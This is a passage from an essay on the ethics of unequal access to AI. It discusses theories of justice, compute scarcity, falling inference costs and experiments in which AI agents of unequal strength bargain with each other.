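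Kolodny thinks such disparities are objectionable only when nothing tempers them. They matter less, or not at all, if they are brief, affect only a few areas of life or are easy to escape. They also matter less if they arise under rules that treat people as equals, or between people who are equals at a deeper level. A few months' advantage in designing computer chips is brief and narrow, unlike membership of a higher caste. The neighbour's position is better if the council must hear both residents and each has one vote, and worse if the same people receive every new model first and use it to get ahead in business, in court and in politics.

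For Kolodny, subordination also requires a real relationship between human beings, in which the weaker party is aware of the other's greater power. A company therefore can't subordinate anyone, though its executives might, and a secret model can't make outsiders inferior while they know nothing about it. Pettit's theory gives the opposite result for secret models, since people can be dominated without knowing it. Kolodny's account offers little support for worries about secret models, but more for worries about a society where everybody knows who has the better AI.

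### Slow diffusion and the "newly disabled"

In *Justice in the Diffusion of Innovation*, Buchanan, Cole and Keohane (2009) start from a belief that most theories of justice share, so that they don't have to settle which theory is right. The belief is that extreme deprivation is unjust if people neither chose nor deserved it. They also count seriously unequal political power and exclusion from the most important forms of cooperation as unjust. When a valuable innovation spreads slowly, deprivation that it could have relieved continues, and people who have the innovation may gain the means to dominate or exclude those who don't.

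Buchanan, Cole and Keohane illustrate exclusion with drugs or other treatments that improve people's mental abilities. Suppose most people take them and learn to work together in new and much more productive ways. Anyone without the treatments can barely take part and becomes, in effect, one of the "newly disabled". A wheelchair user is wronged when a courthouse has no ramp, even if she is rich. They conclude that people shut out by an innovation would similarly have a complaint of justice, however comfortable their lives were. The same could happen with AI if every employee directed dozens of agents and no office had a use for someone who had none.

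The example works only because most people have the treatments. If one worker in a hundred had AI agents, the other 99 could still take part in most ordinary work, but if 99 had them, the last one could take part in almost none of it. So this complaint gets stronger as access spreads, whereas the complaint about domination is usually strongest when very few people have access. Restricting a model to its developer's staff excludes hardly anyone from the working life of society, but when nearly everyone uses a model, the few who can't may be seriously wronged.

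Buchanan, Cole and Keohane propose a Global Institute for Justice in Innovation. It would keep a watchlist of products spreading too slowly because of monopoly pricing, and would first warn the owner privately. If nothing improved, it would warn the owner publicly and could then authorise a country to license the product to other manufacturers, for perhaps one to ten years. The institute itself would pay the owner a fair price, below the monopoly price but high enough to encourage further invention. One possible governing assembly would have eight members each from industrialised countries, developing countries, charities and innovative firms. The proposal assumes only that innovators' rights permit this limited interference, not that innovators are to blame or have a special duty to spread their products.

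Such licences suit drugs better than frontier models. A drug patent must describe the drug in enough detail for a skilled person to make and use it, so a competent manufacturer can usually produce it. Permission to copy a frontier model is worth little without its trained parameters, the methods behind it and a great deal of compute. The proposal allows for extra payments to owners who hold necessary secrets, but with AI the secrets would be most of what a country was paying for. Requiring the developer to sell its service at a regulated price might work better. The institute would have no case against a developer that withheld a model for safety reasons or to do research with it, because monopoly pricing would not be the obstacle to access.

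### The builders' right to refuse

Each of these theories gives people some claim on AI that others built. Robert Nozick rejected such claims in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He argued that if people acquire their holdings justly and pass them on through voluntary exchange or gifts, the result is just, however unequal. He added that acquiring something must not leave others worse off than they would otherwise have been. A person may not, for example, take over the only water hole in a desert and charge whatever he likes. But a medical researcher who makes a new drug from easily available ingredients may refuse to sell it except on his own terms, since everyone else is as well off as if he had never made it.

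By this standard the Chamberlens committed no injustice, and neither does a developer that reserves its best model for its staff. Nozick's condition places more limits on a company that buys up most of the world's advanced chips, because the company didn't create those chips and other people now can't get them.

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh give five arguments for the opposite view, that everyone has a claim to benefit from advanced technology. (Gabriel works for Google DeepMind, one of the companies that would have to honour that claim.) The argument from human rights has already come up. The argument from beneficence is that it is wrong not to do something extraordinarily good when it requires only a minor sacrifice. Frontier models are very expensive to build, but Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that the expense should be weighed against how much good the technology could do. A third argument is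 that technology could reduce inequalities that come from luck, such as where someone is born. A child born in sub-Saharan Africa is fifteen times more likely to die before the age of five than one born in a rich country.

Nozick could accept that a decent person would be moved by all this and still deny that a government may force anyone to act on it. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh recognise that his objection is mainly to coercion, and suggest that people may have a duty of fairness even where nobody may enforce it. That is a fair point about ethics, but such a duty can only support an appeal to the developers' consciences. To justify a tax or a compulsory licence, one has to reject Nozick's view of property as well.

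The argument from global economic institutions comes closer to doing so. On this argument, trade and investment rules unfairly favour rich countries, and those who benefit from the rules or can counteract their effects have a duty to help. Nozick also thought that past injustice should be rectified. He would ask which injustice a particular developer had profited from, whereas Gabriel and Kasirzadeh think the duty can extend to anyone with the power to help.

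The remaining argument challenges Nozick most directly because it concerns how developers came to have their models. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh describe human knowledge as a tree that countless people have tended over thousands of years. Nozick denied that people must pay for public benefits that simply come their way. In his example, your neighbours take turns entertaining the street over a public address system, and you don't owe them a day of your own just because you enjoyed listening from your window. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh answer that AI developers sought out this benefit, collecting publicly available writing on an industrial scale and using it to train systems that they sell.

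This is a good answer to the charge that developers benefited only passively, but it is less clear that it gives everyone a claim. A novelist who has read widely in the public library has also made active use of what others wrote, yet other readers have no right to a share of her royalties. AI may be different because a model can take work away from the people whose writing trained it, but then the claim belongs to those writers. Even Nozick would require compensation if a developer had copied books it had no right to copy, but the money would go to the books' authors, not to a fisherman who has never published anything.

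Gabriel and Kasirzadeh acknowledge this problem but reply that nearly everyone contributes indirectly, for instance by mining minerals, teaching or paying taxes. Since nobody can trace each contribution, they think the best practical course is to share the benefits with everyone. That is a sensible rule for running a fund, but being unable to measure people's contributions doesn't establish that everyone made one. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh concede that a fully universal claim might have to rest on the further idea that humanity owns the earth's natural resources in common.

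Gabriel and Kasirzadeh also question exclusive ownership itself. If I own something, everyone else has a duty to leave it alone, and it is hard to explain how I could impose that duty on billions of people by inventing something. Patents face this difficulty because they forbid others to make the same thing even if they invent it independently. A developer that keeps its model secret imposes less on outsiders, who must not break in or steal it but remain free to build their own. Forcing the developer to provide access would also require its staff to run the model for other people. Someone could therefore accept high taxes on AI profits and still object to compulsory access. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh could agree, since they reject only the builders' claim to *exclusive* benefit and allow builders to earn more than others.

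### Would money do as well?

The conclusion of all five arguments is that people should share in the benefits of AI. Showing that they should also share access to it requires a further argument. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh call the claim about benefits "mechanism agnostic", and accept that governments might satisfy it by redistributing the profits. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) likewise combines redistribution and technology transfer with measures to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading, so a government could follow it and still keep some models from the public.

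A person who is given money can buy a new roof if they would prefer that to an AI subscription. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh defend sharing technology instead mostly on practical grounds. They point out that donors attach conditions to aid, that rich countries haven't transferred enough money, and that mobile phones helped people in poor countries even before institutions improved. These are good reasons to share technology while rich countries transfer too little money, but they would be much weaker if those countries transferred enough.

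A worldwide dividend might also be small. If AI developers made $100 billion a year in profit and governments distributed a fifth of it equally among eight billion people, each would receive $2.50. Even if the whole $20 billion went to the poorest tenth, they would get only $25 each. A free medical advice service in a language they speak could easily be worth more to them.

Within one rich country, however, the difference principle can favour keeping most people away from the best AI. Imagine a country of ten million people, the poorest million of whom live on $20,000 a year. It can use its limited compute to give everyone a ration of the best AI, worth $500 a year to each person, or let fifty laboratories use all the compute for research, which brings them an extra $10 billion in profit. In either case, the government can tax the gains at 40 percent, exempting the poorest million, and divide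 the revenue among them.

With wide access, the other nine million people gain $4.5 billion. The tax on this raises $1.8 billion, or $1,800 for each of the poorest, who also gain $500 each from their own access. With restricted access, the tax raises $4 billion, or $4,000 for each of the poorest.

| Arrangement | Yearly position of each of the poorest million |
|---|---|
| Wide access, gains untaxed | $20,500 |
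| Wide access, gains taxed at 40 percent | $22,300 |
| Restricted access, profits untaxed | $20,000 |
| Restricted access, profits taxed at 40 percent | $24,000 |

Restricting access is the worst option for the poorest if the laboratories keep their profits, and the best if the government taxes those profits at 40 percent. If the tax rate is the same under restricted and wide access, restriction is better for the poorest once the rate exceeds about 9 percent. The example assumes that the tax doesn't discourage research and that the government collects it. On those assumptions, insisting on wide access for the sake of the poorest would leave them poorer than restricting it would.

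But Rawls cared about self-respect as well as income. Restriction leaves each of the poorest $1,700 a year better off than taxed wide access. Wide access would still be better for them if living on a dividend from machines they may not use damaged their self-respect more than the extra $1,700 could make up for. Gabriel similarly argues that redistribution after the fact is not enough, because some inequalities of standing arise from how institutions use technology. Rawls doesn't say how much income would make up for a loss of self-respect, though, so a small difference in income can't settle the matter.

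Rawls also ranks fair equality of opportunity and the political liberties above the difference principle. Money therefore can't make up for what was lost by the student who missed his chance of medical school to someone with a better tutor, or by the residents who can no longer make themselves heard by their council. Nor can it make up for being excluded from most kinds of work, just as paying a wheelchair user to stay at home wouldn't make a courthouse accessible. A government that accepted Rawls's whole theory might therefore set aside enough compute for schools and citizens' groups, let the laboratories use the rest, and tax their profits for the benefit of the poorest.

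## How does AI capability differ from income and other goods that can be shared out?

A government that reserves some compute for schools and taxes the laboratories that use the rest is treating AI much as it would treat money. Theories of distributive justice encourage this, because philosophers mostly developed them with income in mind. A government can divide income into shares of any size. One person's share rarely threatens anyone else, and if this year's shares are unfair, next year's taxes can correct them. AI capability lacks most of these features. Some of the differences strengthen the case for wide access and others weaken it, so the fact that AI is unlike income doesn't by itself support either side.

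### Copies are cheap, but computing time is scarce

A government that gives a farmer $1,000 has $1,000 less for everyone else, but a developer that gives a university a copy of a model's trained parameters, or weights, keeps the original and spends almost nothing on the copy. This strengthens the case for wide access, because the usual reason for limiting someone's share, that a bigger one would leave less for others, doesn't apply to copying weights.

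Once everyone has a model, its developer can no longer charge for it. Many drugs are cheap to manufacture, yet governments grant patents on them so that companies can recover the cost of research. The developer's loss is a reason to pay it, or to let it charge for a few years, but doesn't justify keeping a model from people who would pay for it.

Running the model, however, requires chips, and a chip that is working on my task can't work on yours. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that demand for AI chips still exceeds supply. It puts Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure at almost $10 billion for July to September 2026, compared with $433 million for all of 2023. Compute therefore resembles income, and theories of distribution fit it fairly well.

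Compute for training is harder to divide usefully than income. Someone with half the income can buy roughly half as many groceries, but a developer with half the compute needed to train a frontier model doesn't get half a frontier model. Sharp and colleagues warn that forcing developers to share compute could divert it from large projects that would benefit many people. This is a weaker objection to sharing compute for everyday use, because a million households can share a data centre if each only wants help with letters and homework.

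Some useful models can run without a data centre. According to Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, the best open models that could run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier. For tasks that a year-old model does well, sharing the weights may be most of what is needed. But someone still has to decide who gets to use the newest models or run thousands of agents at once.

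### AI as a delegate

Sharp and colleagues argue that AI agents are delegates rather than tools, which makes unequal access to them unlike earlier technological divides. A tool helps its user get more done, but the user still has to operate it. An accountant has to work at the spreadsheet, for example, and gains nothing from owning ten copies. A delegate can be given a goal, such as finding a cheaper supplier, and will plan and carry out the steps while its user does something else. Running many agents is therefore more like directing a workforce than using a better tool. Delegates can also compete directly, as when two people's agents negotiate on their behalf.

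This matters for distribution because everyone has the same 24 hours. Tools let some people do more with their hours, but delegation lets them get work done that takes hardly any of their own time. Suppose a shopkeeper can spend four hours a day briefing agents and checking their work. If each task takes 20 minutes of her attention, she can direct 12 tasks a day, however many agents she can afford. A poorer competitor who can pay for only ten tasks a day gets almost as much done. If agents become more reliable and each task needs only two minutes of attention, the shopkeeper can direct 120 tasks a day, while her competitor can still pay for only ten. So as reliability improves, how much people get done depends more on how much agent work they can pay for.

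This advantage has limits. Sharp and colleagues cite research in which adding agents helped most on hard tasks, but returns could diminish sharply when the agents were so alike that they duplicated one another's work. Several weaker agents sometimes did better than one stronger agent, especially if they used different models or tools, which is encouraging for people who can't afford the best. Delegation is also still unreliable. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) says real-world use will have to move beyond today's "ad hoc, brittle, and untrustworthy" methods.

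The ability to delegate tasks to AI agents strengthens the case for giving everyone some access. A person's first competent agent might contest a wrong bill or apply for a benefit she didn't know about, while a company's thousandth agent may add little. But having one agent doesn't make her equal to a company that has a thousand.

Unlike cash, an AI agent can also serve someone other than its user. A government that gives a pensioner an agent has to worry, for example, that it will steer him towards a particular insurer. Sharp and colleagues suggest looking into a legally enforceable duty for publicly provided agents to act only in their users' interests. Without such a duty, a free AI agent could be worth less to the pensioner than a smaller amount of cash.

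### Leads that may widen themselves

Developers use their AI to build better AI. The *Technical primer* from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) explains that this could create a feedback loop in which more capable AI does more research, which produces more capable AI. For now, people still set the research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

METR's findings at Anthropic are some evidence that the loop has started. METR estimates that the pace has doubled, but *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the tests are analysed, and falls to 1.4 times if other developers' models are included. Anthropic's own threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress" requires roughly a doubling of the earlier pace that is plausibly due to AI. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right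 now* (Cotra, 2026) reports that the company has told investors it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra thinks it already has.

But a leader that speeds up doesn't necessarily pull further ahead. Suppose two developers are five points apart on a capability index, and each would gain 14 points a year without help from AI. If AI doubles only the leader's pace, the gap grows to 19 points in a year (5 + 28 − 14). If AI doubles both developers' pace, the gap stays at five points, and the follower reaches the leader's current level in about two months instead of four. AI widens the lead only if the leader's AI speeds up its research more than its rivals' AI speeds up theirs. That is more likely when the leader keeps its best model for its own staff.

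Other evidence suggests that the loop is still weak without people in it. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked recent frontier models to invent a training technique as good as a recently published human one that they had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15 percent of the human technique's improvement, despite using thousands of dollars of computing time. This is compatible with METR's finding, since an assistant can double a team's speed without being able to replace the team. Phil Trammell, whose report appears on Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page, argues that even millions of automated researchers might be held back by the difficulty of dividing up their work and combining the results.

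If a lead in AI does widen itself, the timing of access matters. A government can let a fortune grow for ten years and then tax it, but after ten years of pulling ahead, a developer may have no rival left that could check it. This strengthens the case for early access, though mainly for rival developers, universities and public auditors, since giving a million households a subscription would do almost nothing to close the gap. However, sharing the leader's research model would also help more people build even stronger AI, which is desirable only if they can do so safely.

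### Shares that affect other people

Someone deciding whether to give a pensioner another $50 a week can usually ignore whether the pensioner might use it to harm his neighbours. AI capability is different because, like a gun, it can be used against other people who have it. Whether one person's share is acceptable may therefore depend on how many others have a share.

Suppose each person with access to a certain model has a one-in-a-million chance each year of using it to cause a disaster. Adding one more person makes almost no difference. But the chance that at least one of *n* people causes a disaster is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)ⁿ, which is about 0.1 percent for a thousand people and 63 percent for a million. Every one of those million people could truthfully say that giving them access was safe. (The calculation assumes that people act independently and that nobody stops them.)

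With many goods, a government can hold back the dangerous part and share out the rest. For example, it can sell electricity from a nuclear reactor without giving customers any uranium. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) compares AI with nuclear technology but points out that AI is far more general, since it could help to produce many kinds of weapon. The dangerous part of AI may also be harder to hold back, because a student revising chemistry and a poisoner may need similar knowledge. A hosted service can refuse to help the poisoner, but someone who has the model's weights can try to remove the refusals.

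This difference therefore weakens the case for wide access for dangerous uses, but strengthens it for protective ones. If my neighbour's AI keeps her computer secure, criminals can't use that computer to attack mine, just as her vaccination helps protect me from infection. So I have a selfish reason to want her to have the AI, even if I don't care whether her share is fair.

### Gifts that can't be recalled

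If a government pays someone too much one year, it can pay less or tax more the next. If it mistakenly allows a model's weights to be released openly, it can't undo the release, because it can't delete every copy. Users of hosted access have the opposite problem, because the developer can end it at any time. Cash falls between the two, since a government can stop next month's payment but usually can't get back what people have already spent.

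Someone who is unsure whether a model is dangerous has a reason to start with hosted access, because the developer can release the weights later if the model turns out to be safe but can't take them back if it turns out to be dangerous. This weakens the case for open weights but not the case for other kinds of access.

But waiting can also do permanent harm. A patient who needed the model's help may die, and a developer that keeps the model to itself may get too far ahead for anyone to catch up. Sharp and colleagues point out that governments face the "Collingridge dilemma" here. Early on, they know too little about a technology to regulate it well, and by the time they know enough, it is too entrenched to change easily. The argument for waiting is strongest when a few months of testing would settle whether a model is dangerous, and weakest when nobody can say what evidence they are waiting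 for.

### A falling price and a moving frontier

The cost of a given level of AI performance falls quickly. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest cost of reaching particular scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. They found that it fell by about 47 percent a quarter, or roughly 13-fold a year (1/0.53⁴ ≈ 12.7).

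One of the tests is GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in physics, chemistry and biology at PhD level. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 75 percent for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did just as well for four hundredths of a cent. The cost of achieving a given score fell fastest just after a model first reached it, at a rate of 75-fold a year. Two years later, the cost was falling 4.7-fold a year. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance before competition brings the price down.

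Other estimates vary widely. Epoch AI's *how persistent is the inference cost burden* puts the fall at very roughly five- to tenfold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier figures ranging from about threefold to 1,000-fold, depending on the test and level of performance. One reader of Roodman and Bye's article objected that useful work also requires retries, checking and a human to approve the result, and expected those costs to fall much more slowly. Another pointed out that investors are covering AI companies' losses, so prices may partly reflect subsidies. Both objections seem right, but even a much slower fall would matter a lot for policy.

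Suppose a month of help from a very good AI adviser costs $1,000 today. If the price falls 13-fold a year, the same help will cost $77 after one year and about $6 after two. If it falls fivefold a year, the help will cost $200 and then $40. A family that can't afford the adviser now probably can within a few years, without government help. Alternatively, the government could guarantee everyone this level of help now and expect the bill to shrink every year, which is true of few other welfare programmes.

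The falling price therefore weakens the case for a large permanent subsidy, but makes it easier to answer the objection that a guaranteed minimum costs too much. Falling prices do much less for people who need AI as good as other people's. By the time they can afford today's best model, their competitors will be using a better one, and new abilities may be very expensive when they first appear. Epoch AI imagines an AI that can perfectly recreate the web interface of a complex economic model, but charges $50,000 to do it. If that price falls tenfold a year, the task will still cost $5,000 a year later. Some people also can't wait for prices to fall. A student applying to medical school this year won't benefit if an AI tutor is cheaper in two years.

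Dangerous abilities become cheaper too. A developer that refuses to release a model may only delay when others can afford the same abilities, though the delay is useful if people use it to prepare.

### What people can do with the same model

Amartya Sen used the term "conversion factors" for the circumstances that determine what a person can do with a good. In one of his examples, a pregnant woman needs more food than a man of the same age to be equally well nourished, so equal rations would leave her less well nourished. With AI, the conversion factors include skill, electricity, language and data, so a Tamil-speaking farmer may gain less from the same subscription than an accountant in Sydney.

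An AI agent needs access to data for many tasks. It can't check a patient's prescriptions against her test results if the clinic keeps its records on paper, or compare her bank charges if the bank won't give it access to them. Sharp and colleagues describe cloud providers, software platforms and financial institutions as gatekeepers because they control the systems that an agent needs in order to act.

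Unlike money, AI can improve some of its own conversion factors. For example, a chatbot can explain how to use a chatbot, and can translate the explanation. Sharp and colleagues attribute ChatGPT's rapid growth in low- and middle-income countries partly to its ordinary-language interface, which demands less of people than earlier AI tools did. They also cite workplace studies in which AI helped less experienced staff more than their experienced colleagues. Carvalho gives the example of Japan's samurai, whose lifelong sword training was no match for conscripted peasants with rifles. AI could similarly reduce the advantage of some expensive training. But Sharp and colleagues doubt that the workplace findings would hold if tools that assist workers gave way to agents that manage whole processes, since there may be no inexperienced worker left to help.

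This difference strengthens the case for wide access where the obstacle is skill or language, because access helps to remove it. It weakens the case where the obstacle is electricity or paper records. A farmer with six hours of power a day might do better with cash, because he can spend it on a solar panel but can't trade an AI subscription for one.

### AI compared with cash, education, medicines and weapons

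Each of these features is familiar from some other good, but it's hard to think of another good that combines them all.

| | AI | Cash | Education | Medicines | Weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does giving some away leave less for others? | Weights no, compute yes | Yes | Knowledge no, teachers' time yes | Formula no, doses yes | Designs no, hardware yes |
| Does it work on its holder's behalf? | Yes, on many tasks at once | Only by paying someone | No | No | Rarely |
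| Does having more help people get more? | Possibly, through AI research | Yes, through investment | Yes, learning makes further learning easier | Hardly | Sometimes, through conquest |
| Can one person's share endanger others? | Yes, in some uses | Mostly indirectly | Rarely | Sometimes, as when misuse of antibiotics breeds resistance | Yes |
| Can the giver take it back? | Hosted access at any time, weights never | Future payments only | No | Future doses only | Yes, but with difficulty |
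| Does the same quality get cheaper? | Yes, about 13-fold a year | Not applicable | Slowly, if at all | Often, once patents expire | Sometimes |
| What else does the holder need? | Skill, electricity, language, data | Something worth buying nearby | Time, health, a use for it | Diagnosis and care | Training and ammunition |

People who think of AI as education tend to want everyone to have it, while those who think of it as a weapon tend to want licences and background checks. Both may be right about the uses they have in mind.

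### Doesn't money do all this too?

A sceptic can reply that these differences are only matters of degree. A billionaire can already hire a thousand people to act for her. Her money can also buy newspapers, lobbyists and armed guards, and it grows when she invests it. Sharp and colleagues acknowledge that societies already tolerate large disparities in access to lawyers and financial advisers, and the sceptic will say that we can tolerate unequal AI agents too. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) calls it "an open question" whether unequal agents are more troubling than existing inequality, and adds that agents could greatly reduce the power that online platforms have over their users.

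The sceptic is right about several of the differences. Conversion factors don't distinguish AI from income, since Sen used them to argue that income is a poor measure of how well people are doing. Falling prices are only a difference of degree. By Roodman and Bye's estimate, AI is getting cheaper about six times as fast as computing power, but both have become much cheaper, and governments have coped with cheap computers.

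A lead in AI may widen itself if the developer uses its model for research, but this is harder to count as a difference because wealth also produces more wealth. Still, a nurse with $500 in savings can buy the same index fund as a millionaire and earn the same percentage return. She can't get the same return from a developer's private model, because she isn't allowed to use it for research. If the developer sells shares, she can buy a share of its profits, but that gives her no say in how it uses the model. AI therefore differs from wealth in this respect if the leader's private model gives it an advantage that rivals can't buy or match. It isn't yet clear from the evidence whether it does.

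Two of the differences clearly survive the sceptic's reply. A developer can give away a model's weights and continue to use them, whereas someone who gives away a fortune no longer has it. The weights also can't be recalled, while a government can tax back much of what it has given people. Both differences follow from how files are copied, so they would remain even if AI never improved again. The first makes it easier to justify sharing a model, but the second is a reason for caution, because a mistaken release can't be undone.

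Danger to others still partly distinguishes AI capability from income. A rich man who wants to start an epidemic can already pay for a laboratory, but he also needs experts willing to help him, and most would refuse or call the police. An AI that replaced those experts would remove this obstacle, for him and for people who could never have afforded a laboratory full of scientists. The difference is greatest for harms that used to require many accomplices, and small for harms such as arson, which one person could always commit alone.

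The difference between hired people and AI delegates may matter most. The billionaire's money gives her power only as long as other people want it enough to do what she asks. Carvalho describes a possible future in which AI and robots end the mutual dependence between owners of capital and workers. The owners would then have little reason to pay for public education or to support a basic income for people whose work they no longer needed. This would be a difference in kind, because the rich would no longer need anyone's cooperation.

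Carvalho presents this as an unlikely catastrophe. It would require AI that could do nearly all the work, including the physical work, and today's agents still need people to check what they do. But Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the planned build-out of computing power could support more AI agents than the United States has workers. That many agents could do a great deal of work without making human workers unnecessary, so the sceptic can accept the estimate and still say the difference is one of degree. That position becomes much harder to defend for any occupation where employers no longer need to ask a person to do the work.

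## Does an ordinary AI protect someone who faces a better one?

An AI agent good enough to explain a phone contract to a pensioner may still get him a bad price if the phone company's agent bargains much better. Proposals such as Frazier's token allowance and Sharp and colleagues' universal basic agency would guarantee everyone a decent AI while letting some people have better ones. Whether that is enough depends on how far AI is a positional good, one whose value to its holder depends on how much of it others have.

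The economist Fred Hirsch introduced the idea of positional goods in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976). A place near the front of a queue is a simple example, because moving one person up necessarily pushes another down (Xiao 2024). The philosophers Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift concluded that growth can't gradually help the worse off get more from such goods. *Priority and Position* turns this conclusion into a test, under which a good is positional only if increasing the total supply can't help the worse off without changing their relative position.

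AI as a whole fails this test. If everyone's AI gets better at identifying rashes, everyone with a rash benefits, no matter who has the best AI. But AI comes much closer to meeting the test when people use it to compete for something only one side can have, such as a disputed deposit.

### A contest between unequal sides

Suppose a tenant and a landlord both use AI in a dispute, and each side's chance of winning is its capability divided by the two sides' combined capability. The tenant has 2 units of capability and the landlord has 8.

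| Change | Tenant | Landlord | Tenant's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 8 | 20% |
| Both sides get five times as much | 10 | 40 | 20% |
| Both sides get 6 more | 8 | 14 | 36% |
| Only the tenant gets 6 more | 8 | 8 | 50% |

When the tenant and her landlord both become five times as capable, the tenant can do five times as much for her own purposes, such as learning Spanish or looking after her health, but she is no more likely to get her deposit back. Progress in AI could therefore make her much better off while leaving her just as vulnerable to her landlord.

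Giving both sides 6 more units helps her because it quadruples her 2 units but less than doubles the landlord's 8. A universal allowance might work like this. But if the allowance stayed fixed while the landlord's capability grew to 72, her chance would fall to 10 percent, half what it was at the start.

Nobody can measure capability in units like these, and the formula is only an illustration. It also assumes that every contest rewards capability equally. Raising both sides' capability to some power before comparing them relaxes that assumption. If the power is 2, the tenant's original chance is 6 percent, and if it is ½, 33 percent. A low power might suit a hearing where the judge decides mostly on the facts, and a high one might suit a race to buy the last concert ticket.

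A tiny lead is as good as a large one for getting the ticket. *Positional Goods and the Size of Inequality* (2018) calls such goods ordinal, because only rank matters, and distinguishes them from cardinal positional goods, where the size of the gap matters too. Narrowing the gap without closing it would help the tenant in most disputes but would hardly ever get her the ticket.

### What happens when unequal agents bargain

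Researchers have studied bargaining more than any other contest. In one of the first such experiments, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had nine AI models buy and sell 50 products, including cars, electronics and houses. Each model played both buyer and seller against every model, including itself. Both sides knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the estimated wholesale cost. The buyer had one of five budgets, and talks could last up to 30 rounds.

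Zhu and colleagues measured the cost of having a weaker agent by comparing 39 cases in which all the relevant pairs of models had reached a deal. Their baseline was DeepSeek-R1, one of the stronger models, bargaining with itself. Replacing the buyer with one of three weaker models raised the average price by 1 to 2 percent, while replacing the seller instead lowered it by 7 to 14 percent. They describe this second result as lost earnings, but the seller's profit would fall by a larger percentage because its costs stay the same. Houses also dominate the averages, so the figures may not apply to cheaper goods.

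On these numbers, a shopper with a weak agent loses less than a small trader with one. But weak agents also made mistakes that no competent human would make. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, exceeded its user's budget in nearly 12 percent of cases. Some agents told the seller how much they could spend and then paid more than the retail price. Agents with larger budgets tended to bargain less hard, so wealth did not protect users from overpaying.

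These models are now old, and newer ones make fewer such mistakes. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations between AI agents over the quantity and price of goods in a supply chain. They told the agents to reject any deal that would lose money. Models in the cheapest of three tiers still accepted such deals in 19.2 percent of negotiations, compared with 0.6 percent for the middle tier and none for the best. Nearly all the failures came from two older models that don't reason at length before answering. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheap model that does, failed only 2.9 percent of the time.

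This is good evidence for a guaranteed minimum, because it suggests that a modest agent can protect its user from ruinous deals. But such an agent doesn't secure an equal share of the gains. When Liang and Xu paired OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with the weaker GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.2 took 65 percent of the gains as the seller and 52 percent as the buyer. GPT-5.2 held out longer as a seller and earned $931 on average, while GPT-5-mini earned $680 when selling to GPT-5.2.

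A generally better model isn't always a better bargainer. Alibaba's strongest model in the study, Qwen3-Max, kept 27 percent of the gains when it sold to the best models from Google and OpenAI. Differences between models also mattered less than how quickly delay reduced the deal's value for each side, which the instructions told each agent. In the OpenAI pairings, buyers took about 67 percent of the gains when the deal lost value more slowly for them than for the seller, and about 26 percent when it lost value faster for them. Swapping which model bought and which sold moved the split by only 17 percentage points. A tenant who must find a flat by Friday may therefore do badly even if her AI is as good as the landlord's.

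Newer models still differ in how well they bargain. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) had 18 models run a simulated business and bargain with its suppliers. On average, Claude Opus 4.7 captured 81 percent of the available bargaining range, while the Chinese model Kimi K2.6 captured 60 percent. The choice of model made about four times as much difference as the supplier's behavior.

### Did the losing side notice?

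Zhu and colleagues' experiment had no human users, so it can't show whether people would notice that they had a weaker agent. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) can, at least for one unusual group, the company's own employees. In December 2025, Anthropic gave 69 of them $100 each and had Claude interview them about what they wanted to buy and sell. AI agents then traded the employees' belongings without consulting them again.

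Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once. In two, everyone's agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's best model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. The participants didn't know about the difference. One all-Opus market was real, and its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. The other three were simulations.

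In the mixed markets, people with Opus completed about two more deals on average than people with Haiku. From items that sold more than once across the four markets, Anthropic estimated that Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more and bought it for $2.45 less. Both figures are about an eighth of the average price of $20.05. A broken folding bike went from the same seller to the same buyer for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did.

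People with the weaker AI mostly didn't notice their disadvantage. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both parties, participants rated deals made by Opus 4.05 on average and deals made by Haiku 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked their Opus results higher and 11 their Haiku results. With so few people, that split could easily be chance, though some of them may have noticed a small difference.

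These participants saw their results from all four markets before ranking them, so they were better placed to notice a disadvantage than real customers, who see only one price. If an agent cost its user $2.45 on each of 200 purchases a year, the user would lose $490 without any single purchase looking unfair. Sharp and colleagues similarly argue that the law is poorly suited to disadvantages that build up gradually and don't come from one clear wrong. Competition won't help much either, because people who don't know they are losing have no reason to switch to a better agent.

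### Does it matter who gives the instructions?

Giving everyone the same model might not produce equal results. In *Agentic Interactions* (2026), Imas, Lee and Misra asked people to write instructions for agents that would haggle over a used Toyota Camry. The seller could otherwise trade the car in for $18,000, and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000, so there was $4,000 to divide. Participants earned more if their agents did well, and could test their instructions as often as they liked.

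Results varied at least as much among agents based on the same model as among people negotiating for themselves. Participants' personal characteristics explained about 17 percent of the variation, even though the agents had no information about them. Imas and colleagues call the ability to instruct an agent well "machine fluency". They also found that using better models made little difference.

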